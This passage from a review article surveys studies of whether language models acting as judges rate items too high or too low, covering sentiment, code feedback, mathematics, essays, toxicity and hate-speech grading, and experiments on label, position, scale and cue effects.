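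For o3-mini the rates are 43% and 5%, which an unclear boundary can't explain by itself. If ambiguity alone would give any rater GPT-4o's 20% rate, then as a crude estimate, bias accounts for a little over half of o3-mini's neutral-to-positive errors. GPT-4.1's rates fall between those of the other two models, and move closer to o3-mini's when the prompt asks it to reason first.

The annotators all agreed on 2,262 of the sentences, so the right label for these was presumably clear. With the direct prompt, o3-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.797 on them and GPT-4o had 0.895. This suggests that ambiguity doesn't account for all of o3-mini's errors, although F1 doesn't show whether its ratings were too high or too low. One neutral sentence stated only that a property company "acquires, owns, and operates" offices in four cities. With every prompt, o3-mini labeled it positive and explained it as news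 of expansion.

The prompt may account for some of the effect, because it never offered the word "neutral". The models had to answer "YES" if the headline was good for the company's share price in the short term, "NO" if it was bad and "UNKNOWN" if they were uncertain, and the study counted "UNKNOWN" as neutral. A model could be certain that a sentence was neutral and have no natural way to say so. That would push sentences out of the neutral class, which o3-mini used far too little, for 30.6% of sentences. It doesn't obviously explain why five times as many neutral sentences went to positive as to negative. But company announcements tend to be upbeat, so a model that avoids "UNKNOWN" might reasonably choose "YES".

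In the four set-ups above, the models labelled only 1% to 6% of negative sentences as positive, and even o3-mini labelled about 94% of negative sentences correctly. The study is therefore good evidence that some models rate neutral items too high. It also comes close to being evidence that they don't rate negative items too high, at least when the text itself makes the tone clear.

### Wrong work accepted as right

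Language models do rate clearly negative items as positive when the task requires them to find a fault. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked each comment from six of these models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, then judged the same comments.

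Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments. Their true-negative rate, the share of invalid comments they rejected, was typically below 25%. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias.

Accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid. In a set of 1,000 comments, 924 would be valid and 76 invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would approve 887 valid comments and 57 invalid ones. It would rate 94.4% of the comments as valid, only two points above the true share. It would be right about 906 comments, fewer than the 924 that a judge would get right by approving everything.

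Most of these comments were clearly invalid, since the experts had counted many borderline comments, such as unnecessary remarks and optional style advice, as valid. About four fifths of the invalid comments suggested something incorrect, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. All fourteen judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5% of invalid comments. Part of the difference is that it was stricter overall, as it also accepted only 83.8% of valid comments, the lowest rate of any judge. But it also distinguished valid from invalid comments better, with acceptance rates 37 points apart, compared with about 21 for the judge in the example above.

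These results aren't strictly zero-shot. The prompt included a worked example, and the comment displayed in it was labelled "valid". That may have encouraged approval, though it would be surprising if one example accounted for the whole gap. Many judges may also have approved a comment simply because they couldn't find the mistake. A judge that treats "no fault found" as "valid" will have a low true-negative rate on hard material even if it has no preference for the word "valid". (Jain and colleagues went on to correct the judges' totals with human labels, a method that belongs with the other corrections made after the model has answered.)

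Other yes-or-no tasks show errors in the same direction, usually milder ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. Some of those tasks may have been nearly finished, which would make them marginal rather than clearly negative items. A minority of judges, including GPT-5.2, were strict instead.

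Newer models make fewer of these errors when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the verified solutions provided. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, or about 21 errors per model. With the shortest prompt, which contained no examples, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

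That percentage is a share of the judges' errors, not of wrong answers, so it depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong. It also doesn't show how much the models differed. On 124 questions where the judges almost all agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was accepting a wrong answer, and every error by GPT-5.5 was rejecting a correct one. A related Gemini model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more likely to accept them. The reference labels came partly from the judges' majority vote, so any error that nearly all of them made would count as correct.

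Language models are not always lenient when they give yes-or-no verdicts, however. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), for example, the model judging legal answers was stricter than the human raters. The next section covers results of this kind.

### Scores near the ceiling in mathematics

A longer scale can show how highly a judge rates wrong work, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked four open models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem came with ten solutions, half of them wrong. An expert wrote one of the correct solutions, and language models wrote the other nine solutions.

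OpenAI's two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, gave scores heavily concentrated near 10. Since half of the solutions were wrong, many of those high scores must have gone to wrong solutions. The prompt reserved 10 for a solution that was "completely correct" and rigorous, and 4 or below for significant errors. All four judges had the same prompt, so its wording alone can't explain why the Qwen3 scores were so high.

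The size of the inflation is harder to measure because the reference labels record only whether a solution is correct, and a wrong solution with one subtle error might deserve a 6. Son and colleagues therefore measured how well the scores ranked the solutions and did not test whether the scores were right.

The ceiling did little harm to the ranking. A correct solution outscored a wrong one 69.5% of the time with the larger Qwen judge and 71.4% with the larger GPT-OSS judge, where 50% is chance and ties count as half. Each solution's score is the average of 64 gradings, which would reveal small differences between 9 and 10 that a single grading would miss. The ceiling would probably be acceptable to a user who needs only the best of ten solutions, but a user who accepts every solution scoring above 8 would accept many wrong ones.

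The larger GPT-OSS judge scored the experts' correct solutions above the average for the problem only 44% of the time, while each Qwen judge scored 53% of wrong solutions above it. Experts often wrote briefly and left steps to the reader, and the models' solutions looked more complete. Son and colleagues inspected 112 wrong solutions that the larger GPT-OSS judge had scored above average. Of these, 80 skipped steps needed to check the solution, 77 contained plainly incorrect reasoning, and some did both. So even a judge without a ceiling effect can rate wrong work too high, and it may also rate terse but correct work too low.

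Scoring higher than other judges is weaker evidence of inflated ratings than the findings above. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh et al., 2026) had five models judge the same simulated customer-service conversations. For conversations handled by GPT-5.4, the pass rate was 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 58.6% with Gemma 4 31B. There were no human grades to compare these with, so Gemma could be too generous, GPT-5.5 too harsh, or both.

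### Recent models on a seven-point scale

Most of the graded results above come from small models or from models released in 2025 or earlier. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested their ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on the sentiment of 501 sentences, each rated from 1 to 7 by ten people. Across 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale, the average rating was off by 0.07 points, and only one combination was off by more than 0.2. Some models erred upward and others downward. Prompts with and without examples did almost equally well.

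The typical error on a single sentence was only 0.37 points, so this small average can't be the result of large central-tendency errors cancelling out. However, the sentences may have been easier to rate than financial news. Another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote them to express different levels of sentiment, so they probably include fewer flat statements of fact like the one about the property company.

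The same ten models also rated how toxic sentences were. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were on average 0.31 points too high (after conversion to the seven-point scale). Higher scores mean more toxic, so the ratings were on average too harsh. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated the midpoint, zero, as "neutral". The error shrank when longer prompts explained what each score meant.

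## Zero-shot studies that find ratings too low

Besides the ten models that rated toxicity too harshly, models in several other zero-shot studies gave lower or less favourable grades than the reference labels.

### The same headlines in two answer formats

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to judge the sentiment of 213 news headlines. In each prompt, they told the model to answer as a particular survey respondent, with a given age, education and political outlook. In one format, the model rated the headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive), which they call a continuous scale although it has six grades. In the other, it chose between positive and negative. The reference label was the average of eight people's ratings.

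In the binary format, the models answered with the letter K or L. K meant positive in half of the trials and L in the other half, so a preference for one letter would cancel out. If a rating of 4 or more counts as positive, the models called 39.9% of headlines positive on the six-point scale and 24.6% in the binary format. The headlines, models and respondent profiles were the same, so the difference comes from the answer format.

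Lu and colleagues also estimated each format's bias relative to the human ratings. On the six-point scale, the estimate for the group of models was −0.111, with a 95% interval from −0.873 to 0.639. This shows no clear bias in either direction, but the interval is too wide to rule out a sizeable one. For binary answers, the estimate was −0.885, with an interval from −1.735 to −0.023, which only just excludes zero. The two estimates have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The binary estimate is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of answering "positive". If an unbiased rater would call a headline positive half the time, a shift of −0.885 lowers that to about 29%.

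A further test changed which answer meant "positive". When the prompt asked whether the headline was positive, the models answered "Yes" for 23.2% of headlines and "No" for 76.8%. When it asked whether the headline was negative, they answered "No", meaning positive, for 59.3%. If the wording made no difference, the two "No" rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 136%.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for "No". However, the models had no neutral option, and "No" is a sensible answer to both questions if a headline is neither positive nor negative. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who asked only the first question would have found a negative bias, and one who asked only the second would probably have found a positive one.

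A preference for "No" can't explain the low ratings with K and L. In a second experiment, the models supported 74.5% of 210 opinion statements on a scale from 0 to 10 but 60.7% when answering yes or no. A preference for "No" can't fully explain this gap either, because support was also lower than on the scale when the answers were 1 and 0, whichever digit meant support. Opinions have no reference label, so this experiment shows a difference between formats, not an error. Lu and colleagues point out that people, by contrast, tend to say "yes" more often in binary formats. They did not test why the models differ.

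### Scores that come from the writer

The headline labels came from people who read the same text as the models. A reference label can also come from the writer, who knows things the text leaves out.

Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, used 9,961 surveys that fans filled in after baseball games. Each fan rated the experience from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment. The models read only the comment and predicted the rating:

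| Prompt and model | Exact | Within one point | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | −0.96 |
| Custom prompt, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | −0.83 |
| Custom prompt, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | −1.09 |
| Custom prompt, GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 61% | −1.18 |

Most of the shortfall comes from the middle and upper part of the scale. Between 5 and 8, where errors can go either way, they were overwhelmingly too low. Nearly a third of the fans gave a 10, where every error is downward, but they account for only about a sixth of the total shortfall. With the best set-up, predictions for them were 0.42 points too low on average. Without them, the mean signed error would be about −1.02 instead of −0.83. Predictions for fans who had given a 0 were too high, averaging 2.0.

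It is less clear that the model misread the comments. One fan gave a 9 but opened the comment with one bad incident, and the model predicted a 2. A human reader might have done the same. Hong and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the ratings from the comments, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the model's errors and how much from information missing from the comments.

Hong and colleagues discuss three explanations for the low predictions: people may write about what went wrong even when they enjoyed the day as a whole, models may have learned from online reviews that complaints go with low scores, and fans may rate generously. They acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish between these with their data, but they credit the custom prompt with correcting a bias in the model. The prompt told the model not to over-penalise minor complaints, and it reduced the error by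 0.13 points. This improvement is weak evidence about the cause, because an instruction to be more forgiving would bring low predictions closer to the fans' scores whatever had made them low.

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write 345 survey answers, each meant to express a given rating from 1 to 5, and then rate them. The mean signed error was −0.23. Since 73% of the ratings were exact and the rest were off by one, about 25% must have been too low and 2% too high.

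Haiku rated its own answers lower than intended, although a model might be expected to agree too readily with its own writing. Rating its own work wasn't the main cause, because GPT-4o also rated the same answers too low, with a mean signed error of −0.15. Of 69 answers written by a person, Haiku misrated nine, eight of them too low. That sample is small, and a single researcher chose the reference ratings and considered about 14 of them debatable.

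The errors were concentrated in answers meant to express a 2, which Haiku rated 0.66 points too low on average. It must therefore have given at least two thirds of them a 1. Haiku may have rated these answers too harshly, or it may have written them so negatively that 1 was the right rating. No human readers rated the generated answers, so we can't tell which.

Vera Pichardo suggests that the cause was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The writer's temperature was 0.7 and the rater's was 0, so the writer may have produced vivid text that the rater then scored cautiously. The study didn't test this by changing either temperature. The explanation also fits the 2s poorly, since a cautious rater would presumably move them toward the middle of the scale rather than down to 1.

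### Neutral texts that lean both ways

A test that uses only neutral texts avoids the problem of errors at the ends of the scale. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five models 7,323 tweets from the SemEval-2017 competition and 12,748 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, all of which human annotators had labelled neutral.

The study's main measure is a "false negative rate", or "FN rate", which is the share of neutral texts that the model failed to label neutral (one minus the recall for neutral). "Negative" here does not refer to sentiment. The rate counts neutral texts labeled positive as well as those labeled negative, so an FN rate of 90% could come entirely from ratings that were too high.

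Chen and colleagues also report the two kinds of error separately, as shares of the neutral texts:

| Model | Tweets called positive | Tweets called negative | Comments called positive | Comments called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 39.6% | 39.1% | 10.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
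| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1% | 33.3% | 17.1% | 54.5% |

Three of the five models leaned clearly toward positive on the tweets, and all five leaned toward negative on the Reddit comments. Llama 3.1 8B labeled most neutral Turkish reviews positive, but it labeled twice as many neutral Reddit comments negative as positive. The models and prompts were the same for both datasets, so a general preference for the label "positive" can't explain the results.

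Chen and colleagues suggest that models associate certain words with a sentiment regardless of context. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled as negative a remark expressing surprise that tomorrow was Monday, with the explanation that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. Errors correlated with the share of words from categories such as work and leisure. But the study grouped texts by that share and correlated it with each group's average error rate, which can make the link look stronger than it is for single texts. It also didn't test whether changing the words changed the label.

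The labels may partly explain the reversal. GoEmotions annotators marked emotions, and a comment that expresses no particular emotion can still be critical. A smaller classifier trained on the SemEval tweets had almost no lean on tweets (14.3% positive, 13.0% negative) but called 43.2% of the neutral Reddit comments negative and 14.0% positive. Since this classifier also shifted toward negative ratings, as the large models did, the cause may lie in the comments or their labels.

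### Estimating severity with the Rasch model

A low grade can mean a weak item, a harsh rater or a demanding criterion. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, estimates these separately when several raters grade the same items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use it for summaries of news articles, which raters graded from 1 to 5 on dimensions such as coherence and fluency:

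$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives grade $c+1$ rather than $c$. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of item $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of getting a high grade on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold between the two grades. Each pair of neighbouring grades has its own threshold, so the steps of the scale need not be equal.

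Suppose, with invented numbers, that a summary has quality 1.0, the dimension has difficulty 0 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a rater with severity 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so if the grade is either 3 or 4, it is a 4 about 62% of the time. For a rater with severity 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and it is a 4 about 38% of the time.

Severity has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every rater's severity and every item's quality would leave the predictions unchanged. The researcher therefore has to fix a reference point. Cong and colleagues fitted one severity model to eight human raters and another to 17 language models. This suited their question of whether people and language models find the same summaries hard to grade, but it means their main analysis doesn't show whether the language models were harsher than the people. The basic model also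 gives each rater a single severity for the whole scale, so central tendency may look like no bias.

### Severity across essay graders and versions

Sunkavalli preregistered the essay audit's hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and used the human scores as the zero point. The Rasch model fitted the scores imperfectly, so Sunkavalli also checked the results against plain differences in points.

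On the Portuguese exam essays, 11 of the 12 models scored below the human reference. The shortfall ranged from 23 points out of 1,000 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model, scoring 30 points above the reference. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under the older Nova Lite's.

The 1,400 English essays, which two trained raters scored, are better evidence that the models were too harsh. All 11 models tested on them rated the essays below the human average on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the shortfall ranged from 11.6% of the scale for Nova 2 Lite to 31.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas the two human raters differed by at most 1%. On the set with a scale from 1 to 6, Haiku's scores were about 2.1 points too low.

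The audit also compared successive versions of the same models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of version | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, but they went in both directions, so newer models weren't consistently harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity could change while agreement with human scores, measured by QWK, stayed the same. That prediction failed, since QWK clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Software changes on the commercial platform that ran the models could have contributed to the shifts.

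Sunkavalli also varied the prompt and settings. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the models' order of severity (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one changed it more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five part scores shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. Changing the temperature moved the average score by at most 9 points. None of this explains why the models were harsh. One untested possibility is that they had only a written guide, whereas trained raters usually practise on scored examples.

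### When a high grade is unfavourable

On some scales, such as hatefulness, higher ratings are harsher. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings so that they could compare the models' severity with people's. The main comparison used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

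All nine models marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human did. The study calls this *low* severity, because a severe rater in a Rasch model gives low grades, and high grades here mean more hate. In everyday terms, the models were strict. Their grades were numerically too high and too unfavourable to the comments, so a reader has to check how a scale is coded before calling a bias upward or downward.

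The results also varied by question. Every model was especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", but the models were generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After examining the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the extreme questions more literally than people do. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less ready to mark comments as hateful. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less ready to mark comments as hateful, but this correlation could reflect newer training methods.

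### How the tasks compare

| Items | Scale or answer format | Reference label | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1 to 6 | Average of eight readers | Five from 2024 | No clear bias |
| Headlines | Positive or negative | Average of eight readers | Five from 2024 | Too low |
| Fans' comments | 0 to 10 | Fan's own score | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 | Too low |
| Generated survey answers | 1 to 5 | Rating the writer was told to express | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o | Slightly too low |
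| Neutral tweets | Three classes | Human annotators | Five, up to GPT-4 Turbo | Too high for three of five |
| Neutral Reddit comments | Three classes | Human annotators | Five, up to GPT-4 Turbo | Too low |
| Portuguese essays | 0 to 1,000 | One score of unknown origin | Twelve, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Too low for 11 of 12 |
| English essays | Differs by set | Two trained raters | Eleven, up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Too low |
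| Hate speech | Ten graded questions | Scores estimated from many raters | Nine, including GPT-5.4 | Too unfavourable |

The length of the scale doesn't explain the direction of the bias. Models have rated too low with two classes and with a thousand points, and both too high and too low with three classes. Other studies have found that models rate Amazon reviews and videos too low, and score clock drawings too close to the middle of the scale.

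The type of reference label may matter more, but none of these studies changed who supplied the labels while keeping the texts and models the same. The baseball result might shrink if the labels came from people who had read only the comments. The English essays don't have this problem because the human raters and the models graded the same texts.

Some models appear in more than one row, and their severity changes with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the English essays too low by 31.4% of the scale, but the survey answers by only about 6%. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient on the Portuguese essays and too harsh on the English ones by 19.1% of the scale. The two sets of essays differ in language, rubric and human raters, so this comparison can't show which of these changed Llama's severity.

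## Experiments on what causes the upward shift

The upward shift has five main candidate causes, and each predicts a different result when a researcher changes the prompt, the model or the item:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a label, such as "B" or "5" | Give the same label a different meaning | The errors follow the label |
| Preference for a position in the list | Reorder the options but keep their labels | The errors follow the position |
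| Favourable habits learned in training | Compare the same model before and after that training | The later version rates the same items higher |
| Surface cues in the item | Add or remove the cue without changing the quality | The grade moves with the cue |
| Unclear boundary between classes | Define each grade more precisely | Errors near that boundary shrink |

Several causes can act at once. When the boundary between two labels is unclear, many items are close to a tie, and a slight preference for one label could then decide most of them. Annotators, too, often disagree about whether news is neutral or positive.

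### A preference for the letter B

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) separated these causes most clearly, in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small, old chat model that Meta released in 2023, to classify 10,000 snippets of film reviews, half positive and half negative. The prompt offered "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" and ended with an open bracket, so that the next token would be A or B.

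Llama 2 recognised 100% of the positive reviews but only 15% of the negative ones, so it must have called 92.5% of all the reviews positive. That looks like a severe positive-prediction bias. But "positive" was also the option labelled B and the option listed last, so Papadatos and Freedman rearranged the options:

| Options in the order listed | Expected if it favours "positive" | Expected if it favours the last option | Expected if it favours B | Answer Llama 2 favoured |
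|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative, (B) Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| (A) Positive, (B) Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| (B) Positive, (A) Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| (B) Negative, (A) Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |

Only a preference for B matches every row. Swapping the labels, as in the second row, changed the favoured answer to "negative", which rules out a general preference for "positive". B was still last in that row, so only the reversed lists rule out a preference for the last option.

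Papadatos and Freedman then replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", which raised the model's overall accuracy from 57.5% to 85.5%. The model now had a bias in the opposite direction, smaller than the original one. It called 25% of positive reviews negative and only 4% of negative reviews positive, although they write that the change seems to have removed the bias. The new prompt also listed "Positive" first instead of last, so the remaining bias could come from the letter N, the last position or the meaning of "negative".

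This result is old and covers only one small model and a two-class scale, so it doesn't show that newer models favour B. The label swap is still a useful method, because without it a preference for a letter would have looked like a preference for good reviews.

### Scores that gather on a few numbers

Numbers are labels too, and a model might favour some of them. Licht and colleagues found that scores on a scale from 1 to 9 bunched on a few values, and they suggest that training makes some number tokens more likely than others. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Licht and colleagues didn't test whether such frequencies cause the bunching.

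Their own results suggest that a fixed preference for certain digits isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B favoured 1 and 8 when scoring campaign advertisements but 6 when scoring fear of immigration in survey answers, although both tasks allowed the same digits. Bunching also doesn't necessarily push scores upward, since a model that overuses 8 would overrate items that deserve a 6 and underrate those that deserve a 9.

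Models that grade the quality of answers often give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. The preferred response often scored above 8 out of 10, and the rejected one scored only slightly lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so the two tied in 42.5%. The same subtraction gives 69% for InternLM2.5 20B. These figures show that the scores were compressed, but not that they were too high, because the worse of two responses can still deserve a 4.

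### Changing the order and names of the grades

If a judge gives too many 5s because it favours the numeral, renaming the grades should spread its scores out. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with five judges that graded chatbot responses from 1 to 5. They replaced the numerals with letter grades or Roman numerals, and in other runs they listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order. On a benchmark of 2,780 responses, these shares of the scores changed:

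| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letter grades, E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals, i to v | 16.5% | 33.0% |

Most of the changes were small. With the reversed rubric, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average across all scores, and by about 1.2 points among those that changed. Any rewording might change some borderline scores, and Li and colleagues didn't test a neutral rewording for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the instability comes from the order and names.

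Renaming the grades mostly preserved the shape of the overall score distribution, except for Qwen3 8B, the smallest model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5 under the standard prompt, and the new names didn't fundamentally change that pattern. This is evidence against a preference for the numeral 5, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the top grade, because "A" and "v" still mean the best.

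*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour grades at certain positions in the rubric, some more strongly than others. If the grades are listed from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last position would seem lenient, and reversing the list would make it seem harsh. Listing the grades in a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models. But agreement with human grades improved mainly for the models with a strong position preference, so position probably explains little of the other models' disagreement with people.

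### Changing the number of grades

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, tested whether finer scales make models neglect some of the grades. They used direct-decision models, which choose from a supplied list without writing any text, so the results may not apply to chat models. To measure how much of a scale a model uses, they calculated the effective number of grades:

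$$\text{effective number of grades} = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of items that received grade $j$. A model that uses five grades equally often scores 5, and one that gives only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, scores 2.

The models graded the same 1,400 items from each of three datasets on scales with 2 to 14 levels. Gao and colleagues set the boundaries between levels so that the reference labels were spread almost evenly, and they randomised the order of the options. With two levels, the effective number of levels used by JEV 1.13, a commercial model, differed from that of the reference labels by 4.1%. With 14 levels it differed by 45.6%, so the model used the equivalent of about seven levels.

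The direction of this compression varied. Across 36 ordinal datasets, JEV's most frequent grade was in the lower part of the scale on 21, the middle on 9 and the upper part on 6. For the smallest model in another family, KEV, the counts were 15, 9 and 12. Adding grades makes a model underuse more of the scale, but whether its ratings end up too high depends on the model and the task.

### Numbering, rubrics and unclear boundaries

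Some changes to the prompt push scores in one direction. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, score texts on 16 scales. Changing one feature of the scale moved about a fifth of the texts to a different third of the scale. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts moved, and the models rated many more texts as highly toxic when the scale included negative numbers.

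Jo and colleagues suggest that the models took 0 to mean "not toxic". A harmless comment that gets the lowest grade, 1, on a scale from 1 to 5 should get −2 on a scale from −2 to 2, but a model that reads 0 this way would give it 0, the midpoint. A mildly toxic comment would then get +1, three quarters of the way up the scale. The upward shift occurred even though every prompt explained the midpoint and both ends. Sentiment scores, where negative numbers have a natural meaning, were much more stable.

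In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the scale that inflated toxicity ratings also had negative numbers, running from −3 to 3. Changing only the scale moved a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the average effect of changing scales was just 0.07 points.

Jo and colleagues reasoned that if vague criteria caused these results, a detailed rubric should make the scores more consistent across scales. Their rubric made almost no difference. However, it divided toxicity into several dimensions and did not describe each number on the scale, so it could have improved how a model identifies toxicity without correcting how it interprets the 0. The test also would not detect a rubric's benefit if the ratings improved equally on every scale.

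Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts, which did describe each score, reduced the average size of the toxicity bias from 0.21 points to 0.12. In a separate test of right and wrong exam answers, detailed prompts made nine of the ten models stricter, and wrong acceptances fell from 81.3% of all errors to 52.4%. Both results fit the idea that unclear boundaries cause some of the bias. But the longer prompts also contained more examples and a step-by-step procedure, so it isn't clear which addition helped. The amount of reasoning was apparently not the cause, since lowering the models' reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

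Gao and colleagues tested a different version of the unclear-boundary explanation, in which models err because neighbouring grades are too similar. If so, offering grades that are further apart should help. For each text in a politeness dataset, they showed three grades from the original scale, sometimes close together and sometimes far apart. With the widest spacing, JEV's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 43.6%, but its use of the middle option rose from 22.3% to 68.3%, although that option was correct only a third of the time. Unclear boundaries can't explain this overuse of the middle option, because it grew as the options became easier to tell apart.

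A direct instruction can have a much larger effect than any of these changes. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that telling judges to be strict lowered the average score for unaltered answers from about 8.5 to about 5.5 out of 10. Without human grades for these answers, we can't tell which average was more accurate, but the drop shows that a judge's severity depends partly on how the prompt describes the job.

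### Surface cues and internal activations

Xu and colleagues mainly set out to test surface cues. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added favourable or unfavourable cues while trying to keep the content the same. One cue was a claim that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and its opposite was a claim that 87% had found it unhelpful. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

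Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's scores, by an average of 0.85 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of only 0.24 points for Llama and 0.02 for GPT-4.1, and those averages exclude two kinds of favourable cue that lowered Llama's scores. One of these, the note about satisfied reviewers, lowered them by about 0.46 points. The only favourable cue that clearly inflated Llama's scores was a statement that the answer had been carefully revised, which added about 0.78 points. Favourable and unfavourable cues together would therefore make most judges harsher. The effect may differ for search relevance, where inserting the query into an irrelevant passage sharply raised some models' grades.

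Xu and colleagues also looked for the effect inside three open models. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They compared the activations for the same answer with and without an unfavourable cue, using cases where the cue had lowered the score, and extracted the typical difference as a direction $v$. They then changed the activations $h$ at one layer while the model was grading:

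$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ lowered the score of an answer without any cue, as if the cue were there, and a negative $\alpha$ returned an answer with the cue to nearly its original score. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had roughly half the effect of the matching direction, but at least 2.8 times that of a random direction, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism.

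This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed the scores. Xu and colleagues add that the cues may also act by other routes. The steering experiments covered only three cues, all of which lower scores, so they don't explain a general upward shift. To investigate that shift, a researcher could compare a model's activations on neutral reviews it labels positive with its activations on neutral reviews it labels correctly, subtract the difference, and check whether accuracy improves on neutral reviews without falling on positive ones.

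### Training on human preferences

A popular explanation for leniency is that models learn it from people's preferences. In one stage of training for most chat models, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer pleasant responses, the chat model might learn to be pleasant, and this might carry over to its grading.

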